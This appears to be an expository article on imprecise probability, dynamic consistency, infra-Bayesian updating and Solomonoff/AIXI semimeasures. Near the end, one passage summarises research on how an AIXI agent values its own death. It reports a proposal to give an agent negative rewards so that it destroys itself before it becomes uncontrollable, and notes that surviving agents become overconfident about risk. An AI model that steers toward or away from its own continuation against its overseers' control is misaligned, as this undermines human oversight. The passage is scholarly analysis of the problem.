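In the example, someone who held the single probability $x$ = 0.9 would take the bet if "$X$" faces up, when it is worth 9, and the sure 4 otherwise. This averages 6.5, which is better than the 5 expected without looking. Someone with $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would take the bet either way and expect 5. So looking helps or makes no difference under every probability in the set, yet the maximin chooser pays to avoid looking.

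Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to the plausible decision theories for imprecise beliefs. They don't reject all these theories, but they prefer those that permit you to avoid free evidence to those that require you to. E-admissibility, which keeps any option that is best under some probability in the set, only permits it. After looking, you may take either the bet or the sure 4, so you might reasonably worry about which you will choose, but you aren't required to pay to avoid looking.

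### The reversal in Ellsberg's urn

Choices can reverse even when you can't avoid the information. Suppose you choose by maximin and win a prize worth 1 if you bet correctly on the colour of a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn. Beforehand, you prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because its lower probability is 2/3 rather than 1/3. Now suppose you learn that the ball isn't yellow, and you may switch bets. You are now choosing between red and black. After you condition every member of the set, red has a lower probability of 1/3 and black has 0, so you switch to red.

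You would switch whenever the ball wasn't yellow, and if it was yellow, both bets would win. So you in effect end up with "red or yellow", the bet you ranked lower at the start. This happens because yellow was a hedge for black, and ruling out yellow removes that protection.

Maximum-likelihood updating avoids this reversal, since it gives black 2/3 and red 1/3 after "not yellow". But it produces a different one when yellow loses for both bets:

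| If the ball is yellow | Preferred beforehand | After "not yellow", conditioning every member | After "not yellow", maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| both bets win | black | red | black |
| both bets lose | red | red | black |

No update rule can make the later choice match the plan in both rows if that choice depends only on the outcomes that are still possible. Once you know the ball isn't yellow, both rows offer the same choice between red and black, so you would have to choose the same colour in both, but Ellsberg's pattern requires different colours. Anyone who keeps the pattern must therefore sometimes depart from their plan or let the prize for yellow affect their choice after yellow has been ruled out.

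### Three remedies and their costs

One remedy is to choose the best plan at the start and stick to it. You keep black, and your lower probability of winning stays at 2/3. The drawback is that you keep a bet that now looks worse to you than red, and your reason for keeping it is a prize you can no longer win. Sticking to the plan is easy if you can sign a contract or give instructions to someone else. If you can't, you need a reason to follow the plan when the time comes. Some theories build that reason into the update by recording what you would have received in the cases that didn't happen, as affine measures do.

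Another remedy is to predict what you will choose after each observation, take those choices as given, and choose now on that basis. In the urn example, you predict that you will switch to red, so you value the opportunity at 1/3. You would pay up to 1/3 to be committed to black, or to avoid being told about the ball. If you plan this way, your later choices never surprise you, but you can end up with much less than you could have had.

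The difference matters for the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which is worth 5 to a person who sticks to the plan. A maximin chooser who expects to swap the result for (4, 4) values the toss at 4, so it is no better than taking (4, 4) directly. The argument that randomising favours E-admissibility therefore depends on the person keeping the option the toss selects.

The third remedy restricts which credal sets people may have. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), require the set to be *rectangular*. This means that you can combine any probabilities the set allows for what you will observe with any probabilities it allows after each observation, and the result is always in the set. The worst case overall is then made up of the worst cases after each observation:

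$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{m}\sum_{E} m(E)\,\underline{E}(f\mid E),$$

where $m$ ranges over the probabilities for the possible observations. You can solve a long decision problem by working backwards from the end, and the plan you make at the start is one you will still want to follow. Many robust Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning with uncertain probabilities, rely on the same property.

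Ellsberg's set isn't rectangular if you are going to learn whether the ball is yellow. Yellow can have any probability $y$ from 0 to 2/3, and red, given that the ball isn't yellow, can have any probability $r$ from 1/3 to 1. In the original set, each $y$ goes with only one $r$. To make the set rectangular, you have to allow every pairing, so the probability of red, (1 − $y$)$r$, ranges from 1/9 to 1, even though you know that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red.

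With the larger set, "black or yellow" has a lower probability of 0, at $y$ = 0 and $r$ = 1, while "red or yellow" still has 1/3. You now prefer "red or yellow" from the start, so there is no reversal, but you have lost the preference that the credal set was meant to explain. Likewise, for the painted coin, a rectangular set already gives heads the whole interval before the toss, so the interval cannot dilate further.

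The right set also depends on what you expect to observe. If you will learn whether the ball is red, Ellsberg's set is already rectangular, and "black or yellow" keeps its probability of 2/3. So two people with the same evidence about the urn would need different beliefs about it if they expected answers to different questions. This is hard to accept if the set is meant to describe what the evidence supports, but easier if the set is a tool for cautious planning and the order of observations is fixed, as it often is in engineering.

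### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that problems with sequences of choices show that rational people never have imprecise probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a proposition $H$, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if $H$ is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if $H$ is true and loses $10 if it is false.

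You know that you will be offered bet A, and then bet B as soon as you've decided on A. You care only about money, every dollar is worth the same to you, and your opinion about $H$ won't change. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

If $p$ is the probability of $H$, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25$p$ and bet B has an expected value of 25$p$ − 10. Someone with a precise probability accepts A if $p$ is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so they always accept at least one. If your probability for $H$ is instead the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, the lower expectation of A is −5, at $p$ = 0.8, and the lower expectation of B is −7.5, at $p$ = 0.1. If you apply maximin to each bet separately, you refuse both and give up the $5 you would be guaranteed by accepting them.

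Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this situation would accept at least one bet. He objects to each rule that might guarantee this. One rule is to bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the interval, 0.45. You would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if $H$ is true at exactly $45, and if the evidence can justify that figure, there was little reason to object to a precise probability.

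You could also let your choices narrow your beliefs. Refusing A would then leave you with an interval from 0.6 to 0.8, so you would accept B. Elga objects that, on this view, putting on a rain poncho would make you confident of rain, even though your choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

Or you could plan to accept B if you refuse A. Elga compares Sally, who has refused A and is now offered B, with a Sally who was never offered A. Both care only about money, and accepting B has the same consequences for both, so he argues that rationality can't require one of them to accept B while leaving the other free to refuse. He likens a bare rule against breaking plans to a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to judging whole sequences of choices instead of single ones. Defenders of sticking to plans, such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, answer that doing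 so satisfies people's desires better overall, as it does for the person who keeps black in Ellsberg's urn.

### Looking ahead to the second bet

A maximin chooser doesn't need a special rule about plans to take the $5. They only need to think about the second bet before deciding on the first. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the calculation:

| | Lower expectation if you accept B | Lower expectation if you refuse B |
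|---|---|---|
| you accepted A | 5 | −5 |
| you refused A | −7.5 | 0 |

You will accept B if you accepted A, and refuse B if you refused A. The choice about A is therefore between 5 and 0, so you accept both bets. Elga (2012) conceded this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, after Teddy Seidenfeld pressed the point in correspondence with him.

This solution also answers the objection about Sally. Under maximin, someone who has refused A will refuse B, just as someone who was never offered A would. But you avoid the bad sequence because you accept A when it is offered, and holding A makes B attractive because the two bets hedge each other.

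In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that this works for any interval. If the interval's lower end is above 0.4, B has a positive lower expectation, so anyone who refuses A will accept B. If it is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a lower expectation of at most 0, while accepting A has a lower expectation of at least 5, because you can still add B. The proof assumes that you are certain you will remember your first choice, keep the same beliefs and go on choosing rationally. Chandler says that Elga gives no reason to want a principle that holds without those assumptions. Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise and can only invite readers to imagine the case.

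The assumptions matter in practice. If you don't know that B is coming, you refuse A and then B, and you miss the $5. A person with a precise probability would still accept one of the bets. But Elga's argument is about someone who knows both offers in advance, so this case doesn't support it.

Chandler also shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance violate even his weaker principle. Suppose you think you are equally likely to accept or refuse B, whatever you do about A. At $p$ = 0.8, accepting A is worth 0 (the average of 5 and −5) and refusing it is worth 5 (the average of 10 and 0), so you may refuse A. When B arrives, you may refuse it too, because at $p$ = 0.1 it is worth −7.5. However, no single member of the set makes both refusals best.

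Isaac Levi, who defended E-admissibility, accepted this consequence. He saw no obligation to use the same distribution in two separate decisions. Sarah Moss similarly argues that a person can sometimes refuse A, change their mind about which member of the set to go by, and then refuse B. This would be easier to accept if the person had learned something between the two choices, but in Elga's example they learn nothing, and they knew at the start that they could have had $5.

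Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires. They reject the demand that your past choices should never add up to something worse than another sequence you could have chosen, because it doesn't help you decide what to do next. That is a fair objection when you couldn't have foreseen the loss, but here you can foresee it before the first bet. Their stronger objection is that your decision about B may depend on what you did about A. The table above shows why a maximin chooser who already holds A has a good reason to accept B.

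The problem disappears if someone offers the two bets as a package. *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley, 2012) gives the example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 70 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. A ticket that pays £1 if its colour is drawn costs 10p for yellow, 10p for blue and 30p for red. A cautious bettor might refuse the yellow and blue tickets separately, but all three together cost 50p and always pay £1, so the package has a positive expected gain under every member of the credal set.

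Precise probabilities aren't enough to prevent the problem either. *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), an Oxford lecture handout, considers a similar pair of bets that each win 2 or lose 1. Under risk-weighted expected utility, which uses precise probabilities but lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes, some people must decline both. The bettor in Elga's argument avoids the problem by combining a precise probability with ordinary expected utility.

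Mahtani objects to the replies on different grounds. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet unstably, so they can't predict what they will do about B and use that prediction when they decide about A. This may well be true of people who choose arbitrarily among the options their beliefs allow. The argument is less convincing when applied to someone who has settled on maximin and a definite interval, because the table then determines their choice at both steps.

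Elga conceded that maximin passes his test, but pointed out that it can require people to pay to avoid relevant information, as with the painted coin. E-admissibility doesn't require this, the feature Bradley and Steele prefer, but it permits people to refuse both bets. A maximin chooser who could commit to a plan would look at the coin and still take the bet on heads, for an expected value of 5.

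## Can an update keep account of outcomes that did not happen?

When the bettor hears that the ball isn't yellow, they switch from black to red because conditioning drops the prize for yellow from the calculation. Infra-Bayesianism changes the update to keep that prize in the calculation.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Diffractor (the pen name of Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy, set out the theory. They wanted *dynamic consistency*, which means that an agent who updates and then chooses does what it would have planned at the start. They argued that a set of probability distributions doesn't hold enough information for this.

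### A measure with a constant attached

An *affine measure*, or a-measure, is a pair $(m,c)$. The measure $m$ is a probability distribution multiplied by a non-negative number, so its weights need not sum to one. The non-negative constant $c$ is added to the value of every act. Utilities run from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best.

An *infradistribution* is a closed convex set $H$ of affine measures that values each act by the lowest figure any member gives it:

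$$V(f)=\min_{(m,c)\in H}\Bigl[\sum_{\omega}m(\omega)f(\omega)+c\Bigr].$$

An infradistribution must also assign a value of 0 to an act that pays 0 in every outcome, and a value of 1 to an act that pays 1 in every outcome. A credal set is the special case in which every measure sums to one and every constant is zero. If two sets give every act the same value, they count as the same infradistribution because they lead to the same choices.

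### The update, step by step

Suppose you learn that the event $E$ has happened. Let $g$ be what your plan would have paid in each outcome outside $E$. The update has three steps:

1. Restrict each measure to $E$ by deleting the weights on all other outcomes.
2. Multiply each deleted weight by the payoff $g$ in that outcome, and add the total to the constant.
3. Rescale the whole set so that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1 again. To do this, subtract the new value of 0 from every constant, then divide all the measures and constants by the gap between the new values of 1 and 0.

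If you start from a credal set, the restricted weights form a sub-distribution. Its missing mass is the probability of the outcomes just ruled out, and the constant is that probability multiplied by the average payoff over those outcomes.

In Ellsberg's urn, the probabilities of red, black and yellow are 1/3, λ and 2/3 − λ. After "not yellow", each member of the set keeps 1/3 on red and λ on black, a total mass of 1/3 + λ. If yellow would have paid 1, the constant added for that outcome is 2/3 − λ. A bet on black is then worth λ + 2/3 − λ = 2/3 under every member. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 − λ = 1 − λ, which is 1/3 in the worst case. No rescaling is needed, because payoffs of 0 and 1 still have worst-case values of 0 and 1. Black is therefore preferred to red, with the same worst-case values, 2/3 and 1/3, that "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" had before the update.

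If yellow would have paid nothing, every constant is 0. A bet on red is worth 1/3 under every member, while a bet on black is worth λ, which may be 0. A payoff of 1 on both colours is worth 1/3 in the worst case, so the last step multiplies everything by three. The worst-case value is then 1 for red and 0 for black, so you bet on red, as you planned.

If the urn holds no black balls, a bet on red and a bet on "red or black" pay on the same draws. A maximin chooser therefore values both at 1/3 before the draw. The update keeps the two values equal, so red gets a value of 1 even though it isn't certain.

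*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which describes a small working agent, uses the fact that the steps before rescaling are linear. A program therefore has to update only the corners of the set. For the urn, these are the case with no black balls and the case with no yellow ones:

| If yellow would have paid | Corner | Constant | Red, before rescaling | Black, before rescaling |
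|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no black balls | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | no yellow balls | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | no black balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | no yellow balls | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | no black balls | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | no yellow balls | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If yellow pays 0.5, both bets have a worst-case expected payoff of 1/3. If it pays less, you bet on red, and if it pays more, you bet on black.

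The middle case also shows why a credal set can't always represent the result. Under a credal set, halving all the payoffs of a bet always halves its lower expectation. Here, halving the prize for black makes the bet worth 1/3 at both corners, so its lowest value stays at 1/3.

### Why the plan survives

Take any member $p$ of the original credal set and any act $f$. After the restriction and the addition to the constant, but before rescaling, $f$ is worth

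$$\sum_{\omega\in E}p(\omega)f(\omega)+\sum_{\omega\notin E}p(\omega)g(\omega).$$

This is the expected value that $p$ gave, before the observation, to the plan "receive $f$ if $E$ happens and $g$ if it doesn't". The lowest value over the set is therefore the lower expectation that the plan had at the start. Rescaling subtracts the same number from every act's value and divides by the same positive number, so it can't change their order. If you write $f_Eg$ for the combined plan, the whole update is

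$$V(f\mid E,g)=\frac{V(f_Eg)-V(0_Eg)}{V(1_Eg)-V(0_Eg)}.$$

Bayes' rule returns when the set has only one member. The payoff outside $E$ then adds the same amount to all three plans in the formula, so it cancels, leaving

$$V(f\mid E,g)=\frac{\sum_{\omega\in E}p(\omega)f(\omega)}{p(E)}=E_p(f\mid E).$$

If you were sure that λ was 1/3, red and black would each be worth 1/2 after "not yellow", whatever yellow would have paid. With several probability distributions in the set, the amount yellow adds to the expected payoff differs from one to another and can change which is the worst case, so a maximin chooser, unlike a Bayesian, can't ignore the branches that didn't happen.

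The update also handles the painted coin, where a maximin chooser would pay not to look. The choice was between a bet that pays 10 on heads and a sure 4. Suppose you see "$X$" facing up, and you would also have taken the bet if "not $X$" had faced up. For a member that gave $X$ the probability $x$, the bet is worth 5$x$ from the branch you are in and 5(1 − $x$) from the other, which adds up to 5 whatever $x$ is. The sure 4 contributes only 2, because this branch had probability 1/2, so taking it is worth 2 + 5(1 − $x$), which falls to 2 in the worst case, $x$ = 1. You therefore keep the bet, and looking at the coin does not leave you worse off.

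### The rest of the plan has to be right

That calculation assumed that you would have taken the bet in the other branch. If you would have taken the sure 4 there, the constant is 2. The bet is then worth 5$x$ + 2, or 2 in the worst case, and the sure 4 is worth 4, so you take the sure 4 in this branch too. Both patterns are stable, but betting in both branches guarantees an expected value of 5, while taking the sure 4 in both guarantees only 4. The update preserves the plan you already have, so you have to compare whole plans at the start to find a good one.

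Diffractor and Vanessa use a similar example to explain the constant. You see a fair coin land, then say "heads" or "tails". You are playing one of two games, but you don't know which and have no probabilities for them. In Copy, you receive 1 if you name the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, if the coin lands tails, you receive 0.5 whatever you say. If it lands heads, you receive 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

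| What you say on heads | What you say on tails | Copy | Reverse Heads | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If you don't randomise, the best plan is to say "tails" every time. Now the coin lands heads. Both games gave heads a probability of 1/2, so conditioning on heads doesn't help you tell which game you are playing. Each answer earns 1 in one game and 0 in the other, and you seem to have no reason to prefer either.

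The constants break the tie. Since you would have said "tails" on tails, the branch that didn't happen contributes 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" brings the totals to 0.5 and 0.75, while saying "heads" brings them to 1 and 0.25, so "tails" has the better worst case, 0.5 against 0.25. But if you would have said "heads" on tails, the constants are 0 and 0.25, and "heads" has the better worst case, 0.25 against 0. The better answer after heads therefore depends on what you would have said after tails.

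### What the consistency costs

After this update, you can't describe what someone believes about the urn without knowing what they were betting on. Two people who start with the same credal set and hear the same announcement can end up with different infradistributions because yellow would have paid one of them and not the other. The result also depends on utilities, so other people can't use it as a report of the evidence.

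Any update rule has to give something up, as the two versions of the urn bet showed. In the terms of Galanis's *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs* (2021), infra-Bayesianism keeps dynamic consistency and gives up *consequentialism*, the requirement that only outcomes still possible should affect a choice. In the urn bet, setting $g$ to 0 has the same effect as a yellow ball that pays nothing. It makes you choose red even if yellow would have paid the prize, so it is not a neutral way to ignore the other branch.

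The update can also fail. Suppose you see that the ball is black, and red and yellow would both have paid nothing. The worst case is an urn with no black balls, where a payoff of 1 on black is worth no more than a payoff of 0, so the final step divides by zero. Bayes' rule fails in the same way after an event of probability zero, but here a single member of the set that rules out black is enough to stop the update, even though nearly every member gives black a positive probability.

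The remedy is to spread a prior over several infradistributions. The gap between the values of 1 and 0 then plays the role of the probability of the evidence in Bayes' rule. You multiply each hypothesis's prior weight by its gap and rescale the weights to sum to one. If a second hypothesis says that at least 10 of the 90 balls are black, its gap after a black draw is 1/9, and it receives all the weight because the first hypothesis has a gap of 0. The agent can therefore keep updating as long as at least one hypothesis in the prior has a nonzero gap.

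Unlike an ordinary probability, however, the gap depends on payoffs in the outcomes that the observation rules out. For "not yellow", it is 1/3 (the observation's lower probability) if yellow would have paid nothing, and 1 (its upper probability) if yellow would have paid the prize. How far an observation supports a hypothesis therefore also depends on those payoffs. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, which works through the update for a concrete case, found a related weakness. An agent's updates become extremely sensitive to outliers when it cares a lot about things that its earlier observations made unlikely.

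A more basic objection is that your present self may be right and your past self wrong. Once the coin has landed heads, it isn't obvious why someone who is now indifferent should defer to an earlier ranking of plans. Kosoy replies that people could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since a prior is subjective too, and that the useful question is what happens if the earlier self can enforce its view. This is a good answer for someone designing a learning algorithm, because its performance guarantees are stated relative to the prior. It is weaker for a person who has become better at reasoning since making the plan, and Kosoy accepts that an earlier self may sometimes have reason to trust the later one's judgement more than its own.

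### Consistency without the constants

You can also update consistently with ordinary probabilities by discarding some of the distributions in the credal set. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) applies Bayes' rule only to a subset that depends on the choice you faced and the option you picked.

Their example, in the colours used here, has an urn in which red has probability 1/3 and black has between 1/4 and 5/12. Conditioning every member of the set on "not yellow" gives red a probability between 4/9 and 4/7. If both bets lose on yellow, you planned to bet on red, so the update keeps only the members that give red at least 1/2 after conditioning. If both bets win on yellow, you planned to bet on black, so it keeps only those that give red at most 1/2.

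One updated belief, with the probability of red at exactly 1/2, would satisfy both conditions. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no single belief works for both problems once a third option is added. This option pays 19/36 on either red or black and the same as the other bets on yellow. The original choices are still best at the start, but they stay best after the update only if the probability of red is at least 19/36 in the problem where yellow loses and at most 17/36 in the one where yellow wins.

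This method has the advantage that the updated beliefs are still probabilities. But it guarantees only that the option you picked remains best among those that agree with it outside the event. The infra-Bayesian update preserves the ranking of all such options, which helps if your first choice later becomes unavailable.

### How much does the update rule matter?

Kosoy acknowledged in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), that a rule equivalent to this one had already appeared in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. Under their rule, you compare two acts after an event by extending both with the same act outside the event and checking which extended act you preferred beforehand.

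Maximum-likelihood updating of the urn is an instance of this. It uses the best possible payoff outside the event, so it kept the plan only when yellow won. If you instead use the payoff your plan would have given there, you keep the plan in both cases.

Kosoy told Filan that the new parts were the description in terms of affine measures, an equivalent description that uses only the values of acts, the connection with reinforcement learning, and the application to problems where someone predicts the agent's choice.

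Kosoy went further in a later discussion under Abram Demski's *[Closed] Job Offering*. Another commenter had said that the theory's guarantees for learning agents depended on generalising imprecise probability far enough to get a good update rule. Kosoy wasn't sure this was true, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. Kosoy was also unsure how general the infradistributions needed to be, since the early results on learning pointed to a class even narrower than credal sets.

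The teaching material has moved the same way. Diffractor and Vanessa now advise newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of their own sequence, which uses obsolete notation. Gelb's outline mostly uses credal sets and covers learning, regret and planning, but it doesn't list the update rule as a topic. In principle, an agent that compares whole policies from the start doesn't need the rule, because the lower expectation of each policy already includes every branch. The rule is useful when the agent can't work out a complete policy in advance and has to choose again after each observation.

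## What does a universal learner do when its predictions do not sum to one?

Ray Solomonoff's mixture of programs can learn to predict any pattern a computer can produce. Its predictions generally sum to less than one, and so do those of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter built on the same idea in 2000. Some researchers treat the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, while others treat it as ignorance about what happens next. The agent may choose opposite actions depending on the interpretation.

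### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor is based on a machine that reads an endless series of coin flips as its program and prints a string of 0s and 1s, which it can't erase. The predictor gives a string $x$ the weight $M(x)$, the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$. A particular 10-bit program has probability 1/1024, so short programs count for much more than long ones. After seeing $x$, the predictor gives probability $M(x1)/M(x)$ to the next symbol being 1.

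If the machine can run every possible program, $M$ is a weighted mixture of a vast number of hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains what this guarantees. Suppose a predictor loses one bit each time it gives a probability of 1/2 to what happens, two bits for 1/4, and so on. The mixture's total loss is then at most $-\log_2 w$ bits more than that of any hypothesis with weight $w$. For a weight of 1/1024, that is 10 bits, however long the sequence.

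The shortfall comes from programs that print a few symbols and then halt or run on without printing anything more, like program C in this mixture:

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 forever |
| B | 1/4 | 0 forever |
| C | 1/4 | a single 0, then nothing |

The string "0" has weight 1/2, because B and C both start with it. Of its two continuations, "00" has weight 1/4 and "01" has weight 0, so together they fall short of 1/2. Weights like these form a *semimeasure*, in which the continuations of a string may together weigh less than the string itself. The *semimeasure loss* of a semimeasure $\nu$ at a string $x$ is the difference:

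$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_{a}\nu(xa).$$

The loss at "0" is 1/4. After a 0, the predictor assigns probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2 to another 0 and probability 0 to a 1, so its probabilities for the next symbol sum to only 1/2.

### Why the faulty programs stay in

You can't weed out every program like C, because one that has printed nothing for a year might still print something tomorrow.

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, you can write a program that calculates the predictor's forecast at each step and prints whichever symbol has the lower probability. The program's output is a computable sequence, but the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2.

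Solomonoff required only a weaker kind of computability, an approach that Leonid Levin later made rigorous. A computer can list all programs, but it can't list only the reliable ones. It can run them all for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to its estimate of $M(x)$ when that program prints $x$. The estimate approaches $M(x)$ and never falls, but you can't tell how much further it will rise. Functions that a computer can approximate from below in this way are *lower semicomputable*. The mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures is itself lower semicomputable, whereas a mixture of all computable probability measures is not computable.

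Sterkenburg doubts that this gains much. A prediction is a ratio of two weights, and the ratio can move up or down as the estimates of those weights improve. The predictions are therefore only *limit-computable*, meaning the approximations eventually settle on the right value but no intermediate value is a reliable bound.

If limit-computable predictions are good enough, you may not need semimeasures. Wyeth (2026), in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, describes a limit-computable mixture of only ordinary probability measures. The method treats each program's output as a growing list of constraints on the probabilities of strings. If the output becomes contradictory or stops, the method keeps the constraints collected so far and fills in the rest with a fixed rule, so even a faulty program yields a complete probability measure. Programs that were already reliable are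 unchanged. The proof is not peer-reviewed, and Wyeth gives it a small chance of containing errors. If the proof is right, the missing probability comes from requiring the weights themselves to be approximable from below.

### Normalising the predictions

*Solomonoff normalisation* removes the shortfall by rescaling the predictions at every step:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(xa)=\nu_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{\nu(xa)}{\sum_{b}\nu(xb)},$$

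starting from a weight of 1 for the empty string. In the three-program mixture, the first symbol is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because all three programs print something. After a 0, normalising ignores C and gives another 0 a probability of 1.

Normalising does not harm prediction when the data come from a computable probability distribution. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that the normalised weights are never smaller than the originals, so the usual guarantees still hold. Normalising can even help when only part of a sequence follows a pattern, for example when every second symbol repeats the one before it and the rest are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, showed that the normalised predictor learns such patterns, while the original can fail to.

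But you can rescale in more than one way. If you instead consider only programs that print at least two symbols, C drops out from the start, and the probability that the first symbol is 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe a method of this type and say its main disadvantage is that the probabilities depend on how far ahead you look. Lattimore and colleagues consider Solomonoff's version the most attractive but accept that it isn't the only one.

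Normalising also makes it impossible to approximate the weights from below. People often defend Solomonoff's predictor by saying that real methods can approximate it even though no computer can run it exactly. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that normalising makes this defence harder to maintain.

### From prediction to action

AIXI has to choose actions as well as predict. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are environments, meaning programs that take in the agent's actions and return percepts. The weight of each environment is $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for it. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under the whole mixture, where the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is

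$$V_\nu^\pi=\sum_{t}\sum_{h_t}\gamma_t\,r_t\,\nu^\pi(h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is a history of $t$ steps, $\nu^\pi(h_t)$ is the probability that the policy and the environment together produce it, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

An environment can also stop sending percepts after the agent acts. The formula then counts the rewards already received and adds nothing for later steps. AIXI therefore already assigns a value to the missing probability, and the dispute is about what that value means and whether it is right.

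### The missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death as the point at which the environment returns no percept. The agent then takes no further actions, because its policy needs a percept before it can choose again. The probability of dying at a given step is the semimeasure loss at that step divided by the weight of the history so far.

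An environment whose probabilities sum to less than one is provably equivalent to a more familiar model. This model adds an extra percept with a reward of 0 and gives it exactly the missing probability. Once the extra percept appears, it repeats forever. The new environment's probabilities sum to one, and every policy keeps the same value because the extra percepts add no reward. AIXI therefore acts as though death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though nobody explicitly set that reward.

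Whether 0 is a bad result depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment exactly and can take an action that is certain to kill it. The agent avoids this action if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, but takes it if all rewards are negative.

Moving the zero can therefore reverse the choice, as it did with the contracts and the bankrupt company. Suppose an agent can stay alive with a reward of 0.9 at every step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the discounts sum to one. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the value of staying alive falls from 0.9 to −0.1, so the agent chooses death, which is still worth 0.

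Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device. An agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it could, before it became too intelligent for people to control. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The proposal also relies on the missing probability in the agent's model corresponding to the destruction of the actual machine. If it doesn't, the agent will pursue something other than its own destruction.

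### Surviving makes the agent overconfident

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience. But all of that experience comes from steps it survived.

Suppose an environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step. Normalising produces a safe version with the same percepts and no risk of death. If the agent starts with equal belief in the two versions, the odds of the dangerous one fall by a factor of 0.9 with each step the agent survives:

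| Steps survived | Belief in the dangerous version | Estimated risk at the next step | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | about 11% | about 1.1% | 10% |
| 50 | about 0.5% | about 0.05% | 10% |

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in a risky environment, relative to its safe version, never rises while the agent is alive. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows tends to zero. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because an agent facing a constant risk of 0.1 has no chance of surviving forever, so its estimate never reaches the limit. The practical problem is that the roughly 12 per cent of such agents that survive 20 steps are overconfident.

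The error affects only risks that the agent has taken. If one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff, AIXI will keep choosing the safe action. While it does, the dangerous environment and a version without the fatal drop predict the same percepts, so surviving gives the agent no evidence that jumping is harmless. The agent can therefore become sure it will survive without concluding that nothing could kill it.

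### The missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose another interpretation of the same numbers. They start with the problem that a semimeasure gives weights to events of the form "the sequence starts with $x$", but calculating the expected value of a general utility function also requires weights for more complicated events.

Their extension theorem provides these weights. If the empty string has weight 1, there is exactly one probability measure $P$ over finite and infinite sequences together that satisfies

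$$\nu(x)=\text{the total probability } P \text{ gives to sequences that start with } x.$$

The probability that the sequence ends at $x$ is the semimeasure loss at $x$. In the three-program mixture, $P$ assigns 1/2 to endless 1s, 1/4 to endless 0s, and 1/4 to a single 0 with nothing after it. These probabilities sum to one.

Taken literally, $P$ describes sequences that may end. You can generate one by drawing each symbol with its predicted probability and stopping with the remaining probability. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe sampling from a semimeasure this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for learning among several agents, also interprets the loss at a string as the probability that the sequence ends there.

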